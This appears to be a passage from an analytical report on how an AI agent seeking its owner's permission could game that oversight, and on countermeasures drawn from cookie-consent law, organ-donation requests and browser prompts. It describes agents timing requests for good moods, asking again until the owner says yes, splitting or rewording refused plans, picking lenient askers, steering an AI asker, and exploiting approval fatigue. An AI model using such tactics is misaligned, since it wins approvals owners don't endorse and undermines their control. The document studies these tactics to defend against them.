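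The firm can rule out most of these explanations by randomly assigning each request to a group after the agent submits it. The plans in the two groups will then be alike on average, so any gap larger than chance would produce must come from the timing.

Even then, the agent may have had a good reason for its timing. If it waits until the owner has read the monthly figures, the owner may say yes more often because they understand the plan better. To check whether the agent instead caught the owner in a generous mood, the firm could show the owner a sample of approved requests again, at a quiet time and without the earlier answer. If the owner would now refuse many of the requests the agent timed but few of those sent at random times, the agent's timing probably produced approvals that the owner didn't fully agree with.

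An agent that can recognise a test period might behave well until that period ends, so the random requests should continue indefinitely. The test also misses plans that the agent never submits, unless another rule requires it to ask in a random share of the cases where it predicts the answer will be no.

### Asking until the answer is yes

Suppose the owner says yes to any single request with probability p, and each answer is independent of the others. The chance of a no is 1 − p, the chance of n refusals in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one yes is therefore

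1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each request has a 45% chance of approval, three requests produce at least one yes with probability 1 − 0.55³, or about 83%. That is more than the 80% an agent gets from one perfectly timed request, and it requires no forecast. Five requests raise the chance to 95%. Even an owner who refuses nine times out of ten has a 65% chance of approving at least one of ten requests. An agent that can also choose good days reaches 96% with two requests.

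Repetition helps the agent because the two answers have different consequences. A yes ends the matter and the agent carries out the plan, but a no only lasts until the next request. If the firm needed two yeses out of three randomly timed requests, the chance of approval would be

0.45³ + 3 × 0.45² × 0.55 ≈ 0.43,

which is slightly below the chance for a single request. The agent gains from being able to stop at the first yes, not from the number of times it asks.

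Real answers are rarely independent. If the owner has a settled view of the plan, they will give the same answer each time and asking again gains nothing. Most cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose the owner has a settled view on half of all plans, favorable to 45% of them, and answers afresh each time on the other half. Three requests then succeed with probability

0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.83 ≈ 0.64.

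However often the agent asks, the chance never exceeds 72.5%, because the owner will never approve the plans they have firmly decided against.

Answers given on the same day also depend on the same mood. In the good-day example, three requests on one day produce at least one yes about 76% of the time, compared with 83% for requests on three separate days, because all three may fall on a bad day. An earlier request can also change the next answer. If irritation lowered the chance of a yes from 45% to 30% and then to 15%, three requests would produce at least one yes 67% of the time. If the owner instead grew tired of resisting and the chance rose from 45% to 55% and then to 65%, they would do so 91% of the time.

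An AI agent can repeat a request much more easily than a school board can repeat a lost referendum. A referendum takes months to organise, and voters can easily find out that they rejected a similar measure before. An agent can ask again within seconds and with almost no effort, and a busy owner may not remember the first request, particularly if the wording has changed.

### The European Union's proposed bar on repeat requests

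Websites already raise this problem on a large scale. In the European Union they need consent for most cookies, small files that let a site recognise a visitor, and a site can ask again after a refusal. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting these repeat requests as part of a package of legal changes called the Digital Omnibus. An official said in The Irish Times' *EU proposes doing away with constant internet ‘cookies’ requests* (2025), "If you have declined cookies, it will stand for six months".

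The Commission wanted to add this rule to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, as Article 88a. After a refusal, a site would have to wait at least six months before asking again "for the same purpose". After a yes, it could not ask again for as long as it could lawfully rely on that consent. It would also have to let people refuse with a single click.

The member states' version has since dropped Article 88a but keeps a weaker bar on asking again. A compromise text of May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), moved the bar to the ePrivacy Directive, an older law that already covers cookies, and kept the six-month wait. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the member states' ambassadors agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 that shortens the wait to four months.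 The position also leaves out the Commission's plan for browser-level consent signals, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026).

None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament must adopt its own position before negotiations can begin. Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera?*, a Croatian report from the summer of 2026, counts 1,840 proposed amendments there and says that the members in charge hoped for committee votes before February 2027. Even after adoption, the Council's version would give countries 24 months to apply the cookie rules, according to Playtech's *UE vrea să elimine o parte dintre mesajele enervante*. Some critics of the package do support a longer-lasting refusal. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, calls that aim legitimate but objects to moving the rules into the GDPR.

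A site that asks as soon as the bar allows can make two requests in the first year under a six-month bar and three under a four-month bar. If visitors answered like the owner in the good-day example, with an independent 45% chance of a yes each time, the chance of getting at least one yes that year would be 70% with two requests and 83% with three. Under either bar, a no expires after a few months, while a yes can last much longer unless the person withdraws it.

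### What counts as the same request

A bar on repeat requests works only if someone can tell when a request is a repeat. A site that is refused permission for "advertising" might next ask about "personalised offers". The GDPR makes this harder by requiring companies to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". Narrow purposes help people understand what they are agreeing to, but they also give a company more separate things to ask about.

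An AI agent can reword a request more easily than a website can, because it can write a new version for each person. After the owner refuses to move the accounts to a new payment service, the agent might propose a "trial of faster supplier payments" with the same service.

Splitting the request can work even better. Suppose the agent divides the refused move into three steps: opening an account, copying the supplier list and redirecting the payments. Each step looks minor, and the owner approves each with probability 0.9. If the answers are independent, the owner approves all three with probability 0.9³, or 73%, compared with 45% for the whole move. But splitting lowers the agent's chances if the owner is as cautious about each step as about the whole plan, because all three would then pass only 9% of the time.

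Defining a repeat by its effects would be safer than defining it by its wording or stated purpose. A refusal would then cover any later request that would bring about a substantial part of what the owner refused. In this example, it would cover the trial and the redirected payments, and also the copied supplier list if the agent had no other use for it. The agent shouldn't decide what counts as a repeat, since it gains from a narrow reading. The scheduler could look for similar requests and show the owner the earlier refusal beside the new request. The owner could then decide whether anything important had changed.

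The list of refusals must also cover every agent that works for the firm. Playtech notes that the European bar would apply to one provider and one purpose, so a refusal to one website would not stop another from asking. In a firm with several agents, the same limitation would let a purchasing agent repeat the accounts agent's request. An agent that starts each session without a memory of earlier ones could also repeat its own request by accident. The scheduler should therefore keep the list.

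If the agent may ask again on any day after a six-month waiting period, it can wait for a favorable one. The mixed policy in Varas and colleagues' model suggests barring requests for a fixed period and then drawing the day of the second request at random. This guarantees the owner a rest and prevents the agent from choosing the day.

### When the refusal was the mistake

The case against limiting repeat requests is that a first refusal may be no more considered than a first yes. People refuse because they are tired, misread the question or want to dismiss the request. In the good-day example, when requests are timed at random, 89% of refusals come on bad days (0.49 / 0.55). If the owner's judgment is better on good days, many of these refusals are errors, and a six-month bar on asking again would keep them in place.

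Circumstances also change. The payment service may fix the security flaw that led the owner to refuse, or the old service may double its fees. An agent that could not mention such a change for months would serve the owner badly.

These are good reasons to let people reconsider, but they don't justify letting the agent decide when. The owner should be free to reopen any refusal at any time. The agent could report a relevant change, such as a new price, in a regular summary that contains no request. For plans whose value depends on an early decision, the firm could let the agent ask once more at a random time, with the earlier refusal shown to the owner. This still favors approval, because two requests give the agent a 70% chance of at least one yes if the answers are independent.

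A fairer rule would cover both refusals and approvals. The scheduler could present a random sample of each to the owner again, without showing the first answers, and ask the owner to settle any differences. Mistaken refusals would then have the same chance of correction as mistaken approvals. This works only for approvals that the firm can still reverse. A second review comes too late once an archive has been deleted or a payment completed, whereas a wrong refusal usually causes only a delay. The case for letting a first refusal stand is therefore stronger when the action is harder to reverse.

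### Interruptions and delay

A random schedule will sometimes interrupt the owner in the middle of a difficult phone call. This is unpleasant and can lead to worse decisions, because an owner in a hurry may approve a request without reading it. Fixed dates let the owner set aside time to read, whereas random dates keep both the owner and the agent from preparing.

The owner can avoid requests at inconvenient times by ruling out certain hours in advance, such as evenings and client meetings. But each excluded hour makes the remaining times easier to predict, and leaving only one hour a week amounts to a fixed schedule. The owner could also postpone a request when it arrives. The scheduler should then draw a new time itself and record the postponement as neither a yes nor a no. If it counted postponements as refusals, busy weeks would lower the baseline and could make an honest agent appear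 to be timing its requests strategically.

Random times cause less delay than weekly dates for jobs that need several permissions in turn. The five-step job, which needs at least four weeks with Friday slots, would take about eight working days from the first answer to the last, because each of the four remaining waits averages two days.

Short deadlines are harder to accommodate. If an offer expires tonight, the scheduler has to pick a random time today, so random timing protects the owner only if the agent must submit each plan as soon as it comes up.

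## Having someone else ask

The scheduler in a random draw is a simple third-party asker, because it sends the owner the request at a time the agent didn't choose. But the agent still writes the request and names the person who should answer it. Separating the agent from the asking more fully would mean giving the whole task to someone who has no stake in getting approval.

A doctor who wants to enrol patients in a study may also be treating them, and those patients may fear that refusing would affect their care. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, adopted in 1964 and since revised, sets ethical standards for medical research on people. When a patient depends on the doctor in this way, or may be agreeing under pressure, the Declaration requires a qualified person independent of that relationship to seek consent.

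The rule addresses pressure more than timing. The doctor can still decide which patients to refer and when, and the independent person may still hope many of them join. The owner of a small firm also depends less on an accounts agent than a patient does on a doctor, although an owner who can't pay suppliers without the agent may find it hard to refuse. The Declaration supports the idea that whoever benefits from consent shouldn't be the one to ask for it, but it leaves open how separate the asker has to be.

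### The parts of independence

A fully independent asker has no stake in the answer and no access to the agent's forecast. It also chooses when to ask, how to word the request and who answers. In each row of the good-day example, an asker with no reason or no means to pick good days asks on what is effectively a random day.

| The party that asks | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|
| wants a yes, sees the forecast and chooses the day | 80% |
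| wants a yes and chooses the day, but has no forecast | 45% |
| sees the forecast and chooses the day, but has no stake in the answer | 45% |
| wants a yes and sees the forecast, but must ask on a random day | 45% |

An asker needs a motive, a forecast and control over the day of the request to gain from timing. In theory, removing any one of these eliminates the whole gain.

In practice, each separation can fail. A human asker in the next office can see the owner's mood without the agent's forecast. An asker can also have an indirect stake, as when the agent's developer profits from approvals and also supplies the program that does the asking. Even an asker who gains nothing may help the agent by being considerate. If an assistant brings requests only on the owner's good days, the chance of a yes returns to 80%, although nobody was trying to raise it. An asker without a stake should therefore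 still follow a fixed or random schedule.

Having a neutral asker deliver the request at a random moment doesn't help if the agent can still direct it to a lenient colleague. Unlike timing or the choice of recipient, wording can raise the chance of a yes without any forecast. In the study by Wu and colleagues, for example, people agreed to share unnecessary data about twice as often if they believed the agent needed it. An agent that writes its own requests can encourage such beliefs regardless of when the request is made.

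### Who asks families about organ donation

Hospitals have studied who should ask more closely than most institutions have. When a patient has died but machines still keep blood flowing to the organs, someone has to ask the relatives about donation, either the clinicians who treated the patient or a transplant coordinator, who specialises in arranging donations. In the United States, coordinators work for organ procurement organisations, which are separate from the hospital.

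Observational studies generally found more consent when coordinators took part. Laura Siminoff and colleagues studied 420 potential donors at nine American trauma hospitals. *Modifiable factors influencing relatives’ decision to offer organ donation* (Simpkin, Robertson and colleagues, 2009) reports that families in the study were more likely to donate if they talked to procurement staff before deciding or spent more time with them. In August 1998, during Siminoff's study, the US government began requiring that only trained professionals approach families. Siminoff's team concluded that its findings supported the rule, according to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Organ donations increase when families have good information about the donation process*.

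Other comparisons found similar results. In 707 requests described by Simpkin and colleagues, families agreed 53% of the time when hospital staff asked alone, 62% when coordinators asked alone and 72% when they asked together. A nationwide Dutch study, *Physician Experiences with Communicating Organ Donation with the Relatives*, found that 59.7% of families agreed when the doctor had consulted a coordinator before asking, compared with 26.6% when the doctor had not. But doctors may be more likely to call a coordinator when a family already seems willing, in which case the families who met coordinators would have agreed more often whoever asked.

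A British trial called ACRE avoided this problem through random assignment. A telephone service assigned each of 201 families in 79 intensive care units to be asked by the clinicians alone or by the clinicians together with a coordinator. The clinicians alone obtained consent from 62 of 101 families, and the clinicians with a coordinator obtained it from 57 of 100. The systematic review *Interventions aimed at healthcare professionals to increase the number of organ donors* covers seven studies of extra support for relatives, and only ACRE found no significant gain.

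The trial was too small to show that coordinators make no difference. After adjustment for the donors' ethnicity, age and sex, the odds of consent with a coordinator were 0.80 times the odds without one (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 1.53). Given that 61% agreed when clinicians asked alone, this interval corresponds to consent rates of about 41% to 71% with a coordinator. The result is compatible with a modest gain or a considerable loss, but not with a gap as large as the Dutch one. Hospitals also didn't always follow the assignment. Among the 140 requests made as assigned, consent was 67% with a coordinator and 60% without, a difference that chance could easily produce.

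### Skill and neutrality

Neither ACRE nor the observational studies tested a neutral asker, since coordinators want donations and their job is to arrange them. In ACRE, the coordinator joined the clinicians instead of replacing them, so families in both groups faced the people who had treated their relative.

These studies mostly measure the asker's skill. One study in Simpkin and colleagues' review found that consent fell from 67% in May and June to 31% in the second half of the year, after inexperienced doctors had started work in July. According to *Overcoming barriers and enhancing strategies in organ transplantation systems*, a later randomised trial by Siminoff's team, with 1,603 family decision-makers, found that communication training for the staff who ask raised the rate of consent. A capable AI agent would roughly be a skilled asker who wants a yes, so a firm that copied this model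 would be hiring a better persuader.

An Australian project comes closer to neutrality. *COMmunication with Families regarding ORgan and Tissue donation after death* sets out a plan for nine intensive care units in which a trained "designated requester" leads the conversation about donation, separately from the discussion of the patient's approaching death, and takes a balanced approach. The plan also includes comparing consent rates before and after the change, but these rates can't show whether the requester was neutral, because a good explanation and a pushy one may both raise them.

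A better measure would be how often people later stand by their answers. Simpkin and colleagues cite interviews in which about a third of the relatives who had refused would not make the same decision again, while few of those who had consented regretted it. If that is typical, a more skilful request may correct mistaken refusals. But they also acknowledge that researchers in this field assume more consent is better, and that there needs to be more discussion of when refining a request becomes coercion. An owner should not assume that approving more of an AI agent's plans is better.

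In the Dutch study, families agreed to donation about equally often whether or not the doctor who asked had met them during the hospital stay (39.7% and 38.8%). This suggests that a stranger can ask without changing the answer much, although the study did not assign doctors at random. The timing of the request seemed to matter far more. In one American study, consent was 62% when staff raised donation before the death and 57% when they raised it afterwards, but only 25% when they raised it while telling the family about the death. Hospitals have to ask within hours or days, and some laws require them to ask every family, so a coordinator has much less freedom over timing than an AI agent that can wait for weeks. We therefore can't tell from organ donation how much a third-party asker would reduce what an agent gains by waiting.

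### Chrome's muted prompts

Chrome acts as an intermediary on behalf of the person asked. When it predicts that a user will refuse a website's permission request, it shrinks the request to a small label. The first version, which Harbach and colleagues describe, muted a request if the website was among the 5% whose notification requests users granted least often, or if the user had refused three notification requests in a row within 28 days.

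Google ran an A/B test of this version on 40 million users, comparing muted and ordinary prompts. The muted prompts cut clicks to refuse or dismiss a request by up to 30% and lowered the rate at which users granted permission by less than 5%. But the low-grant list covered only 1–3% of notification requests, and the three-refusals rule applied to 14% of users. Google therefore replaced the three-refusals rule with the prediction model. It now uses the model to decide whether to mute a prompt whenever a user has seen at least four full prompts in the past 28 days, unless the site is on the low-grant list or the user has chosen to mute all such requests.

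A 2024 user study by Harbach and colleagues collected 13,109 responses from 156 countries. Of those who rated the muting, 84% found it at least moderately helpful and 10% felt very or extremely uneasy about it. The most common reason for unease was a lack of control. Only 40% of those asked picked a useful first step for overriding the browser's decision, and 32% said they wouldn't know what to do. The study is limited because Google surveyed users of its own product and only about 1.3% of people who saw the invitation accepted it.

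Muting resembles selective asking, because the requests that users see in full are those they are more likely to grant. But a muted request stays unanswered, and the website gets no permission unless the user clicks the small label. The forecast therefore reduces the number of yeses, whereas an agent would use it to get more. A wrong forecast can still harm users, for example by making them miss a notification they would have wanted.

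An intermediary that held unwelcome requests until the forecast improved would have the opposite effect, like the considerate assistant who brings every request on a good day. A program that forecasts on the owner's behalf should therefore treat a muted request as refused and not look for a better moment. It should also list muted requests so that the owner can see what the agent asked to do.

A website can stay off Chrome's low-grant list by asking only the visitors who are likely to agree, and an owner should avoid giving agents the same incentive. Suppose the owner muted every agent whose requests succeeded less than half the time. An agent that asked on random days and got 45% approval would be muted, while one that waited for good days and got 80% would not. The model has a similar weakness because one of its inputs is whether the user clicked or typed in the five seconds before the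 request. A website might make its request look more welcome by sending it just after a click.

### The dispute over automatic consent signals

Websites that want visitors to accept tracking cookies also control the consent banner, including how it looks, what it says and when it appears. noyb, an Austrian privacy group, argues that only about 3–10% of people want companies to track them online, while misleading banner designs get up to 90% to agree. noyb campaigns against tracking, and its figures combine different studies, but even a much smaller gap would mean that many people who agree to tracking don't want it.

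In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an alternative to consent banners, as Article 88b of the GDPR. Websites would have had to accept and respect a yes or no that the user's browser sends automatically. Users could still have chosen separately for each website and purpose. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, websites would have had 24 months to comply and larger browser makers 48 months to build the feature, with an exemption for news media. Websites would no longer have controlled when the question was asked or how it was worded, because users would have answered before visiting.

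Opponents argued that this would destroy much of the income from online advertising. A study by Implement Consulting Group for Google estimated that consent rates would fall by at least 60–65%, costing European businesses €40–50 billion a year. noyb replied that Google treats the signal as a single off switch for all advertising, although the proposal let people make exceptions. The forecast can also support the proposal, because if most people would refuse once they could do so easily, their present consent is a weak basis for the income that depends on it.

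Publishers raised a different objection, about the intermediary's independence. The European Publishers Council, in *Press Publishers Slam EU Digital Omnibus Council Deal* (2026), welcomed the removal of the proposal because the proposal would have given browser makers more control over publishers' relations with their readers. The worry is reasonable, even though Google opposed the plan, because Google both makes the Chrome browser and sells advertising. A browser maker with a stake in users' answers could design its settings page to influence them, just as a website can with its banner.

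Supporters point to the United States, where twelve states require websites to honour Global Privacy Control, a browser signal for opting out of the sale and sharing of personal data. Kollnig (2026) notes in *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe’s Cookie Banner Problem* that online advertising has not collapsed. That is encouraging, but the signal covers only selling and sharing, so the American experience doesn't show how a broader European rule would affect advertising.

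The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed Article 88b from its draft on 18 June 2026. noyb attributes this to pressure from Germany, France and Poland after lobbying by the advertising industry. On 10 September, 19 organisations, businesses and academics asked for its return (Rijo 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*), but the member states still left it out of their October negotiating position. The European Parliament could still restore it in its own version. The two members in charge disagree strongly, with Marina Kaljurand rejecting any compromise on data protection and Aura Salla wanting deregulation (Ströbele Romero 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*).

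Earlier attempts show why such a signal has to be binding. More than 15 years ago, some browsers let users send a "Do Not Track" message, but the advertising industry ignored it, according to *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*. Germany later created a legal framework for services that manage people's consent, but websites are allowed to ignore the services' signals, and the authorities had certified only one such service by the summer of 2026. An owner's standing refusal likewise protects them only if the payment system enforces it, because an agent that receives the refusal only as advice can still act against it.

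A standing answer is the strictest form of separation, because the agent can't choose when to ask. It suits questions that stay the same, such as whether the agent may ever share customer records. It doesn't suit a decision about a new payment service, because the owner would need to know the price and the risks, which they can't anticipate when filling in the settings. The agent or its developer could also regain some influence by choosing when to ask the owner to fill in those settings.

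### India's consent managers

India is introducing consent managers, companies that act as go-betweens when people are asked for permission to use their personal data. They run platforms on which people can give, review and withdraw that permission. Each company must register with the Data Protection Board of India and is accountable to the people whose consent it manages. To keep it from having a stake in their answers, the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules of 2025 also require it to avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that use the data.

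Indian companies with a net worth of at least 20 million rupees could start registering as consent managers in November 2026, according to The Tribune's *Govt opens registration for consent managers under DPDP Act* (2026). But the board that has to approve them had no chairperson or members as of 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*. The provisions on people's data rights and companies' duties take effect only in May 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well the system works.

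A consent manager's defined role is to provide the platform, which doesn't by itself give it control over when a company asks or how the company words the request. A company could therefore still choose its moment, even if the platform is neutral. The platform would help by keeping a person's permissions in one place, where they can find and withdraw consent they gave carelessly.

### How an agent could game the asker

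An asker who forwards each request on arrival gives the agent back its choice of day. Partial delays give back part of it. If the asker forwards half of the requests on the same day and the rest on random later days, an agent that submits only on good days gets a yes with probability

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.45 ≈ 0.63.

The asker can prevent this by holding requests in a queue and releasing them on a schedule that doesn't depend on when the agent submits them. The asker should also avoid habits that the agent can learn, such as always seeing the owner the day after a submission. With an average wait of two days, a queue delays requests about as long as the schedules already described. If the asker is a person, illness and holidays add to the delay.

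An agent can also time its requests to influence the asker rather than the owner. It could submit forty small plans the day before an important one, leaving the asker little time to check the important plan. The firm can limit how many requests the agent may submit each week and set a minimum time for the asker to review large ones. The weekly limit will delay some useful small plans.

If the agent supplies the wording, the asker only passes it on. A neutral asker may even make a slanted request more convincing, because the owner assumes that someone has checked it. The asker should therefore write the request from a standard form that covers what the agent would do, what it would cost, whether the firm could reverse it and what would happen after a refusal. Where possible, the asker should take the facts from the firm's own records or the supplier. When the asker is a language model, the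 agent's text might also steer it, for instance with an instruction to stress the benefits. Fields that accept only amounts, names and dates make this difficult.

Standard forms leave out context. For example, the accounts agent may know that the current payment service failed three times last month, but the form may have no place for it. The owner could open a separate note, marked as the agent's own case, after reading the neutral version. If the owner has questions, the agent can answer them immediately without regaining control over the timing, because the owner started the exchange. But a conversation gives a persuasive agent more opportunity to influence the owner than a form does, so the firm should keep a record of it. For important decisions, the asker could collect the answers in writing, which may add another day or two.

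An agent that can choose among several askers can pick the one whose requests are approved most often. If one asker succeeds 60% of the time and another 30%, assigning requests between them at random gives an average of 45%, while an agent that chooses gets 60%. The firm should draw the asker by lot and set a rule for which manager decides each kind of request, so that neither the agent nor the asker can redirect a request to a lenient manager. An asker drawn by lot will sometimes know little about the matter and may miss a problem that a regular asker would have noticed.

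The agent may also try to win over the asker, for example by completing a cooperative asker's other tasks first. The firm can prevent some of this by allowing contact only through the submission form. It should also not pay human askers according to approvals or train an AI asker to obtain them. An AI asker trained this way would learn to choose days when the owner is likely to approve, for the same reason that the accounts agent would. The firm could instead judge askers by how often the owner gives the same answer when a sample of requests is repeated later. Using a copy of the agent's own model as the asker is risky even without a reward for approvals, since the copy may share the agent's habits and be easy for the agent to predict.

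This takes more work than a fixed schedule. If a person spent 15 minutes on each request, an agent that needed ten permissions a day would take up two and a half hours of their time. A small firm could use a program with a queue and a standard form for routine requests, and pay an outside bookkeeper to present the few that would be expensive to reverse.

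## Asking whatever the forecast says

A third-party asker can only pass on the requests it receives. If the accounts agent expects a refusal and never submits the plan, the owner won't learn of it, no matter how neutral the asker is or how random the timing. An ask-regardless rule requires the agent to ask whenever the trigger occurs, even if it is almost certain the owner will refuse.

The firm first defines what triggers a request in terms that someone other than the agent can check, such as "any new supplier" or "any payment above €1,000". The agent may forecast the answer, but it may not use the forecast to decide whether to ask, whom to ask or how carefully to explain the plan. A log outside the agent's control records every trigger and what followed, including refusals and unanswered requests.

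The rule doesn't remove the agent's control over timing. An agent that can choose when the trigger occurs, for example by finishing its comparison of suppliers only on a good day, still gets a yes 80% of the time. The firm therefore also needs a fixed or random schedule.

### A week of 100 requests

Suppose the trigger occurs for 100 plans in a week. The agent forecasts a yes for 80 of them and a no for the other 20, and 90 of its forecasts are correct.

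| | Owner would say yes | Owner would say no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent forecasts a yes | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Agent forecasts a no | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

An agent that asks only when it forecasts a yes makes 80 requests and gets 76 yeses, an approval rate of 95%. Under the ask-regardless rule, it makes 100 requests and gets 82 yeses. Of the 20 extra requests, the owner refuses 14 and approves six, for plans the agent would otherwise have dropped.

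Anyone reading the selective agent's log would think the owner objects to one plan in 20, when the true figure is almost one in five. The extra refusals also show the owner what the agent keeps planning to do. If most of the 14 involve paying suppliers early, the owner can change the agent's instructions.

An agent that only wants as many yeses as possible has no reason to hold back, because asking about everything brings 82 instead of 76. It gains from silence only if a refusal costs it something. Say a yes is worth 1 to the agent and a refusal costs c. The owner would approve six of the 20 plans for which the agent forecasts a no, so asking about one of them is worth, on average,

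0.3 − 0.7c,

which is negative once c exceeds about 0.43. In Cursor's simplified reward, a rejection costs a third as much as an acceptance earns, so an agent trained that way would still ask about these plans on average. A bar on repeat requests raises the cost, because a single no then closes off the plan for months. A firm that adopts such a bar has more need of an ask-regardless rule.

### Hospitals that had to ask every family

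The closest precedent is the American required-request laws of the 1980s, which made hospitals ask the families of eligible patients about organ donation. Caplan, Siminoff and colleagues report in *Increasing Organ and Tissue Donation* that before these laws, staff at Vanderbilt Hospital failed to ask about 23% of eligible donors between 1984 and 1987. In another study, half of the health professionals said that fear of upsetting a grieving family kept them from asking.

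Lawmakers wanted more organs but had already rejected two stronger measures, taking organs without consent and paying for them. Requiring staff to request donations removed only the staff's choice not to ask, and families could still refuse. They hoped more families would donate if more had the chance.

Oregon and New York passed the first of these laws in 1985, and 44 states had one by 1988. In 26 states, staff had to write on the death certificate that they had asked and what the family had answered, which comes close to an ask-regardless rule. The other states only required hospitals to have a procedure for telling families about donation. Congress adopted this weaker version nationwide in 1986. According to the federal agency that then ran Medicare (HCFA, 1998), hospitals' procedures had to make families aware that they could decline as well as donate.

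In *Public policy governing organ and tissue procurement in the United States* (1995), Siminoff, Arnold and colleagues investigated why these laws had not produced more organs. They reviewed all 10,681 deaths at 23 hospitals over 20 months, chose 841 cases in which the patient could have donated, and interviewed 1,809 professionals who had cared for these patients. Staff had approached the family in 73% of the cases. They were less likely to raise organ donation if the patient was a woman or was on a general ward, so they still used discretion about whom to ask, despite the duty to ask. Families' consent rates were 46.5% for organs, 34.5% for tissues and 23.5% for corneas.

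Refusals therefore limited donation more than failures to ask did. *Options for Increasing Organ Donation* (DeJong, Drachman and Gortmaker, 1995) reports a similar pattern at 69 hospitals, where 33% of potential donors donated, 36% of families refused and staff did not ask in 17% of cases. If the families who weren't asked had agreed as often as the others, asking them all would have raised donation from 33% to about 41%. The gain would have been smaller if staff had skipped families they correctly expected to refuse.

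Their guesses may have been poor. Caplan and colleagues cite a survey in which health professionals expected about three-quarters of the families they approached to refuse. That estimate would have been right for corneas in the 23 hospitals but much too pessimistic for organs.

Organ donation rose by 10% to 20% in four of the first ten states with such laws and stayed level or fell in the other six. Ohio's donations rose by nearly 50% in the first six months and then stagnated, but kidney donations rose by 30% when the state made a serious effort to enforce the law in 1989. New Jersey's strong law led to many more referrals of possible donors, but fewer families consented. Caplan and colleagues think poor compliance by hospitals was probably the main reason for the weak initial response. They also warn that other changes in those years, such as seat-belt laws and the AIDS epidemic, make the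 effect of the laws hard to isolate.

An ask-regardless rule for an AI agent is meant instead to let the owner decide on every plan that sets off the trigger, so it can succeed even if the number of yeses barely changes. Compliance should also be easier to secure, because a payment system can block a transfer until the owner has answered, whereas nobody could force a doctor to start a painful conversation. In the hospitals, a death left a record whether or not anyone asked, so Siminoff's team could find eligible patients by reading the charts. A firm's trigger should likewise be an event that leaves its own record, such as an invoice or an expiring contract. If the trigger is "when the agent has a plan", nobody can tell how many plans the agent dropped.

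### Reviews from satisfied customers

Hospital staff had little to gain from a high rate of consent, but a business that wants good reviews has a clear motive to choose whom it asks. A hotel might send its guests a short survey and invite only those who gave high scores to post a public review. The average rating would then mislead readers, even though every review is genuine.

*Soliciting and Paying for Online Reviews*, a guide from the main US consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), tells marketers not to limit their requests to customers they expect to be positive. In published answers, FTC staff write that the agency's rule on fake and misleading reviews, in force since October 2024, doesn't specifically prohibit asking only customers who seem happy. They add that the practice could still violate the FTC Act, the broader law against unfair or deceptive conduct.

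The rule favors businesses that ask everyone. If a company emails all its customers and one of them is an employee who posts a false review, the company isn't liable under the rule. It is also easier to verify that a company asked everyone than that it had a good motive. An investigator can compare the customer list with the list of people contacted, without establishing what the company expected each of them to write.

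Selective requests for reviews mainly harm readers, but an AI that is selective about asking permission also takes decisions away from the person who should make them. The comparison with reviews therefore applies only to the record of answers. A developer that advertised a 95% approval rate for its accounts agent would mislead other firms in much the same way as the hotel misleads travellers. It would also mislead itself if it used the approvals to judge whether the agent's plans were good.

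### The limits of attention

The main drawback of asking about everything is approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the AI company's agent for programmers, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands in those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people approve without reading.

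Anthropic also tested how often people notice a dangerous request. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. They caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a program that checks each command and blocks risky ones, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

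Anthropic published these results when it announced that the classifier would replace manual approval as the default for most customers, and it has a commercial interest in an agent that can work longer without stopping. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real owner. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. Still, modest corrections wouldn't close the gap. However, the classifier has a narrower role than the owner, since it can detect a command that would wipe a disk but can't determine whether the owner wants a new payment service.

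People may become less careful over months as well as within a session. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of code written by humans in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study did not measure its quality directly.

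Many users turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files, and 80 of them involved automatic approval. Some of these users had accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. If a rule to ask whatever the forecast says drives the owner to turn off the prompts, the owner loses the control that the rule was meant to protect.

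The effect of fatigue on the 100 requests depends on how they arrive. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who judges requests perfectly up to a certain number, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request until reliability reaches 20%. Suppose the owner can handle 25 requests before tiring, answers all 100 in one sitting and approves whatever they fail to judge properly. They would judge only about 56 properly. If the 18 unwanted plans are spread evenly through the list, the owner approves about eight of them by mistake, and the log contains 90 yeses instead of 82. With 20 requests a day and a night's rest in between, the owner would catch all 18.

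Turan's own simulation used 125 mostly difficult actions. With the same capacity of 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw everything, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64%. The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to real people, so a firm can't use it to work out how many requests are too many.

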